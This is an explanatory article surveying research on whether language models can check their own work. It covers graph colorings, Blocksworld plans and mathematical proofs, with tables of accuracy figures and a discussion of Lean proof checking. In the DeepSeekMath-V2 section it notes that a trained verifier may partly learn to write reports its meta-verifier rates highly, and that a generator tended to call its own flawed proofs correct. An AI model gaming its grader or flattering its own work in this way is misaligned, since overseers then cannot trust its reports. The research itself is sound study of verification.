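Much smaller models now do better on this game. *CORE* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 puzzles, having it write out its reasoning before answering. The model solved 61% directly, 75% with a self-refinement loop and 78% with a majority vote among eight answers. The vote used about twice as many tokens as the loop. The loop called a verifier 3.2 times on average, so some of its gain may have come from the verifier's verdicts rather than the model's own judgment.

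### What reasoning models do with graphs

Reasoning models color small graphs far better than GPT-4 did, but some of them still invent connections between points. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) tested six such models on coloring 500 eight-point graphs with four colors, which was possible for 306 of the graphs and impossible for 194. The models had to give a coloring or say that none existed. For almost all of them, most errors were calling a colorable graph impossible.

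An invented connection can lead a model to claim falsely that a coloring is impossible, because it adds a constraint that the graph doesn't have. For DeepSeek-R1, 33 of 39 false claims of impossibility would have been correct if the connections it invented had existed. For Grok 3 Mini at its low reasoning setting, this was true of only 17 of 143, so invented connections don't explain most of its false claims.

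A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also tested the explanation without relying on that text. The models most often invented a connection between the last two points, numbered 6 and 7. The researchers built colorable graphs that lacked this connection and would be impossible to color with it. Almost every model made more errors on these than on comparable graphs, which is good evidence that the invented connections were causing wrong answers.

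The researchers also rephrased the puzzle as a story about friends who don't want to wear the same color shirt. DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more errors on the story, while Grok 3 Mini at its low setting made fewer. Unfamiliar wording therefore doesn't always make a puzzle harder, at least to solve.

These experiments tested solving rather than judging a finished coloring, but inventing connections would also cause errors in a verifier. An invented connection between two points of the same color makes a correct coloring look wrong, as it did for GPT-4. One between points of different colors doesn't change the verdict, so this mistake should affect a verifier less than a solver.

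Researchers who need to check colorings reliably usually use a program. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) does so because models' colorings often look plausible but give one pair of connected points the same color or leave out a point. In *Lyria*, Tang, Nuamah and Belle (2025) describe using either a program or a language model to find errors in Sudoku grids and colorings. They warn that the language model may report errors that aren't there, and recommend it for problems where no program is available.

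GPT-4's verdicts from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how well current models can check a coloring. In Heyman and Zylberberg's tests, o3-mini at its high setting made no errors in 2,500 attempts at the eight-point graphs in their standard wording. A model that can track connections that well is unlikely to reject 96% of correct colorings of the same size. It also leaves a verifier no errors to correct, so checking could only help on larger graphs. On graphs with 12 points, six colors and about 50 connections, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini at their high settings had error rates of up to a few percent. Most of these errors were again false claims that no coloring existed. Such a claim comes with no coloring to check, so a verifier would have to search for one itself.

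## Can a model tell whether a plan is valid?

A verifier can check the connections in a colored graph in any order, because no comparison affects another. It has to check a plan's actions in sequence, because each action changes the situation in which the next one takes place. The verifier must track that situation, and one mistake can make every later check wrong. In 2023 and 2024, planning became a standard example of a task on which self-verification fails, but later results have overturned much of that view.

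### A three-block plan, step by step

In classical planning, a state is a list of the facts that are currently true. An action has preconditions, which must all be on the list before it can happen, and effects, which add some facts and remove others. In the notation of Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench*, an action a is possible in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to

new state = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

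where pre(a) is the set of preconditions, and del(a) and add(a) are the facts that the action removes and adds. A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the final state includes every fact in the goal.

The most common test is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. Each of the four actions makes its own preconditions false.

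| Action | Preconditions | Facts it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | the hand holds x |
| Put down x | the hand holds x | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty |
| Stack x on y | the hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x, y is clear |

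Suppose C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | met | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| 2 | Put down C | met | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | met | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| 4 | Stack B on C | met | A on the table, B on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | met | B on C, A in the hand |
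| 6 | Stack A on B | met | A on B, B on C |

The plan is valid. If steps 5 and 6 came before steps 3 and 4, the hand would put A on B before picking up B. The plan would have the same six actions, but it would fail at the fifth because A would be on top of B. A verifier that compared each action with the starting state would miss this error, because B could be picked up at the start.

Checking the valid plan takes 14 look-ups of preconditions, 27 changes to the list of facts and two look-ups for the goal. This work grows in proportion to the plan's length, whereas deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A program called VAL checks plans without errors, and researchers use it as their sound verifier.

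### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati reported in 2023 that self-critique improved Blocksworld results only modestly, because the model accepted many invalid plans. Stechly and colleagues then ran GPT-4 through the self-critique loop they had used for graph coloring. Self-critique raised the share of Blocksworld problems solved from 40% to 55%, the only improvement it produced in any of their tasks. With a sound verifier that identified the first error in each plan, GPT-4 solved 87%.

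Their separate test of 500 verdicts shows why the loop helped. The figures come from a breakdown by type of plan. (The paper's summary table counts 64 wrong acceptances instead of the 49 here.)

| Source of the plans | Valid plans accepted | Invalid plans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 78 of 100 (78%) | 32 of 300 (11%) |
| GPT-4 | 53 of 55 (96%) | 17 of 45 (38%) |

GPT-4 accepted its own invalid plans far more often than the researchers' invalid plans. It did the same with expressions in the Game of 24. But it still accepted its own valid plans at about 2.5 times the rate of its invalid ones. If all problems were equally hard, a filter with that ratio would raise accuracy from 40% to about 63%, so a result of 55% is not surprising.

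GPT-4's explanations were much worse than its verdicts. Given 100 plans that each contained an impossible action, it rejected 70, but named the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions for only 8. Another 100 plans contained only possible actions but missed the goal. GPT-4 rejected 98 of these but recognized the type of error in only 12, mostly blaming an action that was possible. It was probably judging the plans by a looser impression rather than following the state from step to step, which would usually have given it the right reason along with the right verdict.

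On this task, GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when the sound verifier identified the error in a plan, but only 60% when the verifier reported just that the plan was wrong. GPT-4 solved 68% when it made fifteen independent attempts and the sound verifier picked a valid plan from them. Blocksworld was the only task in the study on which accurate criticism clearly worked better than repeated attempts.

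Kokel and colleagues tested plan validation in 13 settings, including Blocksworld, package delivery and household chores. In their multiple-choice version, the model had to say whether a sequence of actions contained a malformed action, contained an impossible one, missed the goal or was a valid plan. GPT-4o got 53.85% right, where guessing would score 25%, and 61.54% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%. Validation was its second-weakest task of seven. The paper's introduction reports 52.5% for validation, but in the results table that is the score for judging whether an action can ever become possible. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview did better, scoring 63.08% on multiple choice and 90.00% on yes-or-no questions.

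### Telling the model to check every action

The clearest evidence against the early verdict is *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, wrote plans and criticized them without outside help. If it judged a plan to be wrong, it received the plan and the criticism and tried again, up to ten times, and the last plan counted as its answer. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. It reached 89.3% when the model criticized each plan five times and a majority vote decided. With a sound verifier in the same loop, accuracy reached 91.5%.

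The critique prompt contained the rules of Blocksworld and told the model to do three things for each action:

1. Take the action's preconditions from the rules.
2. Verify whether they are met.
3. Apply the action and write down the resulting state.

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of this prompt one after another and tested each version on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. In the table, each of the last three versions also leaves out everything missing from the versions above it. The first plan was right for 55% to 57% of problems with every version.

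| Critique prompt | Final accuracy | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, eight worked checks, five votes | 84.6% | 14.0 |
| Full prompt, eight worked checks | 79.7% | 6.3 |
| Full prompt, no worked checks | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Without the rules | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Also without the three numbered steps | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Also without "verify each action" | 57.5% | 3.4 |

Self-critique barely helped with the shortest prompt, even though that prompt told the model to evaluate the plan carefully and verify it with a chain of thought. So a general request to reason in writing was not enough, and most of the benefit came from telling the model what to write.

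Each round takes two calls, one for the plan and one for the critique, so the loop with the short prompt lasted 1.7 rounds on average. At most 7% of problems can therefore have used all 11 rounds, and the loop must have ended for the others because the model accepted a plan. Since 42.5% of the final plans were wrong, the model accepted a wrong plan on at least 35% of the problems.

In a printed example where the full procedure worked, the model rejected three plans in a row, at steps 9, 9 and 7, and each time correctly identified an impossible action. It then accepted a valid plan with eight actions.

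Bohnet and colleagues did not compare their loop with independent attempts that used as much computation, an omission that Huang, Chen and colleagues had criticized in earlier successes. But extra attempts help little without a way to choose among them. In Stechly and colleagues' experiment, taking the most common of 15 plans raised GPT-4's score only from 40% to 42%. Computation alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the loop's gain of more than 35 points.

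### Missing knowledge or a missing procedure?

The early models may have failed because they didn't apply the rules to each action in the plan, rather than because they didn't know the rules. GPT-4's prompt stated every rule of Blocksworld but, as in the graph coloring test, left it no room to work through a valid plan before accepting it.

The DeepMind experiment supports the same conclusion, because the model's weights were identical in every row. Removing the rules from the critique prompt lowered the score by about 5 points, and removing the instructions on how to check lowered it by another 17. These figures are only a rough guide to how much each part matters, because the order in which the researchers removed the parts may affect them, and because a model trained on a lot of text about Blocksworld can manage without being given the rules, which it couldn't do in an unfamiliar setting.

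A model also has to be able to carry out the procedure when told to. With similar prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld at all. GPT-4o also did poorly on *ACPBench*, even though its prompt included two worked examples with written reasoning. However, its answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, which is probably too few to write out every state of a longer plan. By comparison, o1-preview's responses to multiple-choice questions averaged 5,705 tokens.

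Newer models need less instruction. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 and GPT-4o for yes-or-no verdicts on plans from PlanBench, an established set of planning tests. GPT-5 was right 99.59% of the time, even at its low reasoning setting, and GPT-4o was right 80.37% of the time. Readers can work out the acceptance rates from the precision and recall in the same table.

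| Model | Valid plans accepted | Invalid plans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 0.5% |

GPT-4o was already a good filter on this test, because it accepted valid plans at more than 20 times the rate of invalid ones. Its mistakes were mostly rejections of valid plans, and GPT-5 avoided nearly all of them. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show whether GPT-5 has better knowledge or checks more thoroughly. The test also used invalid plans from the dataset rather than the model's own, which may be harder to reject, as they were for GPT-4.

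Ramani and colleagues mainly wanted the model to translate each plan into a formal description for a model checker, a program that tests whether the description has a required property. This made the verdicts worse. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 95.89%, and a further 6.87% of its translations gave no usable result. The model checker always judges the description correctly, but the description may not match the plan.

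A model can give the right yes-or-no verdict by luck or for the wrong reason. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a harder version of *ACPBench* in which the model must name the first invalid step. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, named it correctly for 93.1% of 130 plans when it reasoned in writing. GPT-4 had succeeded in only 8 of 100 cases on a similar task, which was to name the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions. The tests are not identical, but a model can hardly score 93% on such questions without tracking the state.

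Huang, Zhang and colleagues also looked for information that models have but don't use. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell whether a proposed answer was valid. One task was to say which facts change after an action, as a verifier must do at every step of a plan. Averaged over Qwen3.5 models of several sizes, the probe was right 88% of the time on this task, and in 45% of cases it was right when the model's own verdict was wrong. These results suggest that the activations often held the information needed for a correct verdict, although a probe trained on labeled examples may find patterns that the model doesn't use in its reasoning.

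Training can also teach the procedure. In *ACPBench*, training an 8-billion-parameter model on the benchmark's tasks raised its score on yes-or-no validation questions from 46% to 80% in five settings left out of the training. The model answered without examples or a request for written reasoning, so writing out each step may not be necessary after enough practice. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write down each action's preconditions and effects as they planned, and used VAL to correct their mistakes. The trained models produced valid plans up to 94% of the time. This shows that practice in checking can improve planning, though it was not self-verification, because VAL supplied the feedback.

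### Disguised names

Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but gives the actions and conditions misleading names. "Stack B on C" becomes "overcome B C", which requires "pain B" and "province C".

GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on the familiar names. When Stechly and colleagues disguised those names, it rejected 100 of 103 valid plans (97%) and accepted 5 of the 500 plans overall. Self-critique lowered its planning score from 4% to zero. But GPT-4 could hardly write these plans either, and even with a sound verifier it solved no more than 14% of the problems.

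Gemini 1.5 Pro did much better with the DeepMind procedure. Its accuracy on Mystery Blocksworld rose from 22.3% to 37.8% with self-critique and voting, compared with 37.3% with a sound verifier. The last two figures could easily differ by chance, so replacing the model's verdicts with perfect ones would have brought little or no benefit. The model was held back by its ability to write a valid plan. Bohnet and colleagues don't report how often it accepted valid and invalid disguised plans, but a verifier that rejected 97% of valid ones would be very unlikely to match a sound one.

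Familiar wording still helps models write valid plans. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the facts in Blocksworld problems and changed nothing else. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the usual names to 40.0% when every name was new. The model never refused to answer, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible. If new names hurt checking less than planning, as the Gemini result suggests, self-verification should be especially useful in unfamiliar settings. Debnath and colleagues did not test this, which would require asking a current model to judge the same plans under both sets of names.

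### Longer plans

Bohnet and colleagues tested easier and harder versions of three tasks. In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages. In Mini-Grid, a robot finds its way through rooms using keys. The table gives accuracy in percent, without voting. The last column is the gain from self-critique divided by the gain from a sound verifier.

| Task | First plan | Self-critique | Sound verifier | Share of gain |
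|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 | 86% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 | 63% |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 | 30% |

Self-critique achieved a smaller share of the possible gain on the harder version of every task. The last figure is uncertain because a gain of 3.8 points could be mostly chance, and long Mini-Grid prompts sometimes ended the loop early. But we would expect some decline if the model makes occasional mistakes in its record of the state. In the printed example, the record after step 6 lists block 3 as both clear and not clear, because the model failed to delete an old fact. The mistake did not affect the result, but in a longer plan a later action might have depended on whether block 3 was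 clear.

In Bohnet and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, the model's most common error was accepting an invalid plan, and it very rarely rejected a valid one. A verifier that made independent mistakes at each step would instead mostly reject valid plans as they got longer. The model may have tended to assume that a precondition held unless it noticed a conflict.

Length may be less of a problem for newer models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to separate two abilities in planning tests. One of them, judging actions and their immediate results, includes validation and improved strongly with model size and written reasoning. A question's difficulty for this ability correlated only weakly with plan length (0.11), though that figure covers all eight tasks in the benchmark, not just validation. Reasoning models also recheck long plans without a separate prompt. *Analysis of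 Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) includes a summary of a Gemini model's reasoning on a 50-block problem, in which the model compares its plan with the initial state before answering, but the summary doesn't show how reliable that check was.

### Plans in ordinary language

The DeepMind experiments mostly used PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Bohnet and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in ordinary English, with one worked example in the planning prompt and critique templates from Stechly and colleagues. The model did worse at everything in English. With step-by-step reasoning, self-critique raised its accuracy from 20.3% to 29.7% in English and from 39.2% to 65.0% in PDDL. Without step-by-step reasoning, the gains were 0.7 points in English and 7.0 in PDDL. The smaller gain in English doesn't prove that checking was harder, because a model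 that writes fewer valid plans also leaves fewer for its verifier to accept. GPT-5 judged plans in ordinary language almost perfectly, so ordinary language need not be an obstacle for a strong model.

A model that judges complete plans well may still not help as a critic for an agent that acts step by step. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 50 tasks in ordinary language and used a program to validate every action. Models that wrote a whole plan in advance solved up to 78% of the solvable tasks. Agents that acted step by step solved at most 40%, and those with a critic did no better than those without one. An impossible action ended the attempt, and most failures happened this way. The agents could ask for the current state at any time, but they did so far less often than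 they acted.

This fits the idea that models fail when they don't keep track of the state, but it is weak evidence that critics are useless. Each set-up was tested on only 40 solvable tasks, and even gains of up to 20 points from other prompting methods were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. At least one of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was also small and fairly old.

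The other ten tasks had no solution, and the models recognized this in fewer than 10% of attempts. As with graphs that can't be colored, the model has no candidate to check. Qwen3.5-27B's results show how much this differs from validating a plan. With written reasoning, it found the first invalid step in 93.1% of plans, but it correctly answered only 56.9% of questions about which facts can't be reached from a given state, and 6.9% of questions about which actions can't be reached.

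## Which mathematics is easier to check than to produce?

Mathematics has no single procedure for checking answers, unlike Blocksworld, where a verifier can check any plan by applying the same few rules to each action. Some mathematical answers take seconds to confirm, while others take as long to check as to work out. A written proof can also contain a mistake that experts overlook.

### What the verifier has to work with

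The equation x³ − 4x = 15 takes some trial and error to solve, but confirming that x = 3 is a solution takes one line, because 27 − 12 = 15. Factoring 8,633 by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, but one multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 = 8,633. However, substituting an answer back into an equation tests only that answer. If a model gives 2 and −2 as the solutions of x³ = 4x, both pass, and the check doesn't reveal that 0 is missing.

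A verifier can't check a long sum by substitution. To confirm that 4,718 + 2,965 + 8,307 = 15,990, it has to add the numbers again, with the same chance of error. A partial shortcut uses the fact that a whole number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The three numbers leave remainders of 2, 4 and 0, so the total should leave 6, as 15,990 does. But an incorrect total of 19,590 would also pass, because the test ignores the order of the digits.

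Many school word problems fall between equations and sums in how much easier they are to check than to solve. To check that Weng earned 10 dollars in 50 minutes, a verifier can repeat the calculation or run it backward. Ten dollars for 50 minutes is 20 cents a minute, or 12 dollars an hour, which matches the rate given in the question. Running the calculation backward takes no less work, but the steps are different, so the verifier is less likely to repeat the same mistake.

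An informal proof is an argument in ordinary language and symbols. Here is a flawed one for the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is never divisible by 4. An odd number has the form 2k + 1, so the sum is (2k + 1) + (2k + 1) = 4k + 2, which leaves a remainder of 2. The algebra is right, but the claim is false, since 1 + 3 = 4. The proof uses k for both numbers, so it covers only the case where they are equal. To find the mistake, a verifier has to notice this unstated assumption.

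Mathematicians write formal proofs in a programming language, so that a program can check every step against the language's rules. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the most widely adopted of these languages is Lean, introduced in 2013, which reduces the need for repeated checking by hand. The proof about odd numbers would fail in Lean because its author would have to call the numbers 2j + 1 and 2k + 1, and the program would reject any step that treated j and k as equal without a proof.

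Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, give two reasons why formal proofs are easy to check. Each step has exactly one meaning, and each part states its premises and conclusion, so a program can check each part separately. But formal proofs are hard to produce. According to the paper, formalizing a piece of research can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance.

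### Marking 1,860 steps by hand

Much of the evidence on informal proofs comes from olympiad problems. *Hard2Verify*, a paper from Salesforce, collects 80 recent problems from ten competitions and 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A team of 52 annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong. Marking a solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed.

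A step counted as right only if its calculations were correct, it followed from earlier correct steps, and any theorem it used really applied. In an example from the annotators' instructions, step 1 is 1 + 1 = 3, and step 2 adds 5 to get 8. Step 2 counts as wrong because it relies on step 1, even though 3 + 5 is 8. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right, but only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step.

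The researchers then asked 29 models to judge the steps. The table shows six of these models. (gpt-oss-120B is an open model from OpenAI.) A verifier that accepted every step would be correct 58% of the time, so the last column shows each model's accuracy minus that figure.

| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Correct verdicts | Excess over accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
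| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 88% | 30 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 84% | 26 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 38% | 81% | 23 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 75% | 17 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 63% | 5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 90% | 61% | 3 points |

The three generators' verdicts on their own steps were right more often than the steps themselves, which the Salesforce researchers took as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But a model that accepted every step would be right as often as the steps were, so only the excess over that rate supports their conclusion. A perfect verifier would exceed it by 42 points here, the share of steps that were wrong. GPT-5 exceeded it by 30 points, so it could clearly tell right steps from wrong ones. Llama 3.3 exceeded it by 3, so it did little better than if it had accepted every step.

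These figures cover steps written by all three generators, and a model may have more trouble finding its own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's mistakes, so Gemini's mistakes were probably subtler than the others'.

The marking rule also makes a good verifier look better than it is. After finding the first mistake, the verifier can reject the later steps that depend on it, and each rejection counts as another correct verdict. Identifying the first wrong step is a stricter test. When asked directly to do this, GPT-5 was right for 63% of the flawed solutions and Llama 3.3 for 1%.

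Filtering whole solutions is less demanding, because flagging any step is enough to reject a solution. GPT-5 accepted 36 of the 42 right solutions and 10 of the 158 flawed ones, which raised the share of right solutions from 21% to 78%. Llama 3.3 accepted 41 right solutions and 132 flawed ones, which raised the share only to 24%. These figures are pooled, so part of GPT-5's gain could come from recognizing easy problems or weak generators. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest generator, with only 4 of its 72 solutions fully right. But rejecting all 72 would have raised the share only to 30%, so recognizing its solutions can't account for most of the gain.

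The verifiers that missed the most mistakes were roughly the ones worst at solving hard problems. The Salesforce researchers suggest that a model may need a certain level of solving ability before it can check answers at all. They also found that letting gpt-oss-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, reason for longer improved its verdicts considerably, while taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments hardly helped.

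### A verifier with its own verifier

Training can make a model much better at checking proofs. Developers usually train reasoning models on problems with a known final answer, which rewards a right answer even when the reasoning is flawed. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained this way often call invalid proofs valid, and they set out to train a better verifier.

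Experts first scored a sample of model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor gaps 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error 0. The verifier had to list a proof's flaws and then give a score, for which it received

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

This formula doesn't include the list, so the verifier could correctly give a flawed proof a score of 0, list a made-up flaw and still earn the full reward. GPT-4 had a similar weakness when judging plans. It rejected most of the invalid ones, but usually for the wrong reason.

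Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's reports as well. They used these scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws listed in a report exist and justify the score it gives the proof. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. On held-out proofs, the average quality rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored the proofs as accurately as before. However, the meta-verifier supplied these quality ratings, so the verifier may partly have learned to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly.

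The generator was too lenient with itself at first. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed this by rewarding both tasks:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The model now earns 0.24 for a worthless proof if it correctly explains what is wrong with the proof, and nothing if it gives the proof full marks. It earns 1 for a correct proof with an accurate assessment.

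In the final system, a single model wrote the proofs and judged them. For each hard contest problem, it first wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs in response to the criticisms, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts, rather than the trained verifier, graded these proofs. On the problems it failed to solve, the model usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

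Requiring 64 approvals helps when a single check often misses a flaw. If each check had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, all 64 would miss it only about 4% of the time. But if each check also had an independent 5% chance of rejecting a correct proof, only about 4% of correct proofs would pass. The method therefore needs a verifier that almost never reports nonexistent flaws, so the work on the meta-verifier was probably essential.

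### Grading olympiad proofs in 2026

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) asked six general-purpose models to judge model-written olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the smaller models accepted flawed proofs about 13 percentage points more often than the frontier models did, but both groups rejected correct proofs about equally often.

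The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. An instruction to verify every action helped a great deal in planning, but a prompt that called for strict step-by-step marking of proofs cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27%, because the model rejected many correct ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that a step can look inconsistent in isolation even when the structure of the whole proof resolves the problem.

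In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models the harder task of grading flawed proofs. They planted errors, such as a lemma used without justification, in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. This produced 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions, which models graded from 0 to 7. Agreement with experts' grades was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76, while every model scored below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Of four models examined in more detail, three gave between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many on average.

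Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the best model reached only 0.53. Ospanov and colleagues explain that the grader then has to solve the problem as well as mark the solution. If so, checking an informal proof partly depends on being able to produce one, and a model that can't solve the problem loses part of its advantage as a verifier. The study is small, and errors planted in an otherwise perfect solution may be harder to spot than those a model makes naturally.

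### The mistakes that get through

Naik and colleagues read the verdicts on flawed proofs and found two common ways that models miss an error. In one, the model repeats the flawed step in its own words and approves it. In the other, it notices that an argument is missing, supplies one itself and marks the proof as complete. One of their prompts uses this second habit by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. With 12 such prompts, gpt-oss-120B found 137 of 140 errors. Some of these prompts also led it to reject many correct proofs, so the researchers built a separate panel of 12 calls that accepts a proof only if at least eight approve. On one set of proofs, the panel raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

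Verifiers also miss cases that a proof leaves out, as in the example with odd numbers. In one solution in *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal for a single input, then wrote that they were always equal. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases and skipped one. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted both.

A proof can also rely on a stronger version of an earlier result than it actually proved. In an example from Barkallah and colleagues, a solution first shows that a set can't contain both a number and its negative, and later uses this as if it had shown that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but not the second. Their method, which caught the error, has a model rewrite a proof as separate modules, each with its premises and conclusion, and then check them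 one at a time, much as a formal proof checker would.

Research papers are even harder to check. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes how every step after a wrong claim can be valid in itself, leaving no visible sign of the error. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. On *Hard2Verify*, eight runs of checking with GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps, whether the model judged the original solutions or the modular versions. On the papers, which were longer and harder, judging modular versions found clearly more of the known errors than judging the originals. Models also tend to confuse serious errors with harmless typos, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), partly because either can involve only a couple of symbols.

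Using the same model to write and check proofs adds to the problem. *QED* (2026), a system for proving open problems, did this at first, with separate calls for writing and checking. The model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, so the developers made the verifier more independent. They report this as an observation from development, without figures.

### A sign error among 722 manuscripts

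On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Another 14 needed repairs, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls normal for frontier mathematics. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how many mistakes the model had already caught.

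About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers did. Lean would have rejected a step that depended on a wrong sign, but the withdrawals are weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable, because all three resulted from one error and more than half of the papers had no code.

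A paper's Lean code also doesn't always cover its main result. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

### What a proof checker leaves open

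When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use. Nobody has to read the proof or trust its author. This makes Lean close to a sound verifier, though its core has had at least one bug that could have let a false theorem through. Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. After Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, the mathematician behind Xena needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it.

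The checker can't determine whether the formal statement matches what people meant. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone could carelessly write this in Lean as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. That statement compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake would be noticed, because Lean would accept no proof of a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone tried to repair the theorem by adding the condition a > 0 but typed a < 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem would apply to no value of a, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. Keles (2026) makes the general point in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that proofs need no outside review, but definitions do. So when one model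 writes both the statement and the proof, someone else should read the statement.

A theorem's formal statement can be far easier to read than its proof. One of OpenAI's papers takes 199 pages to show that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so it is unlikely to mean something unintended.

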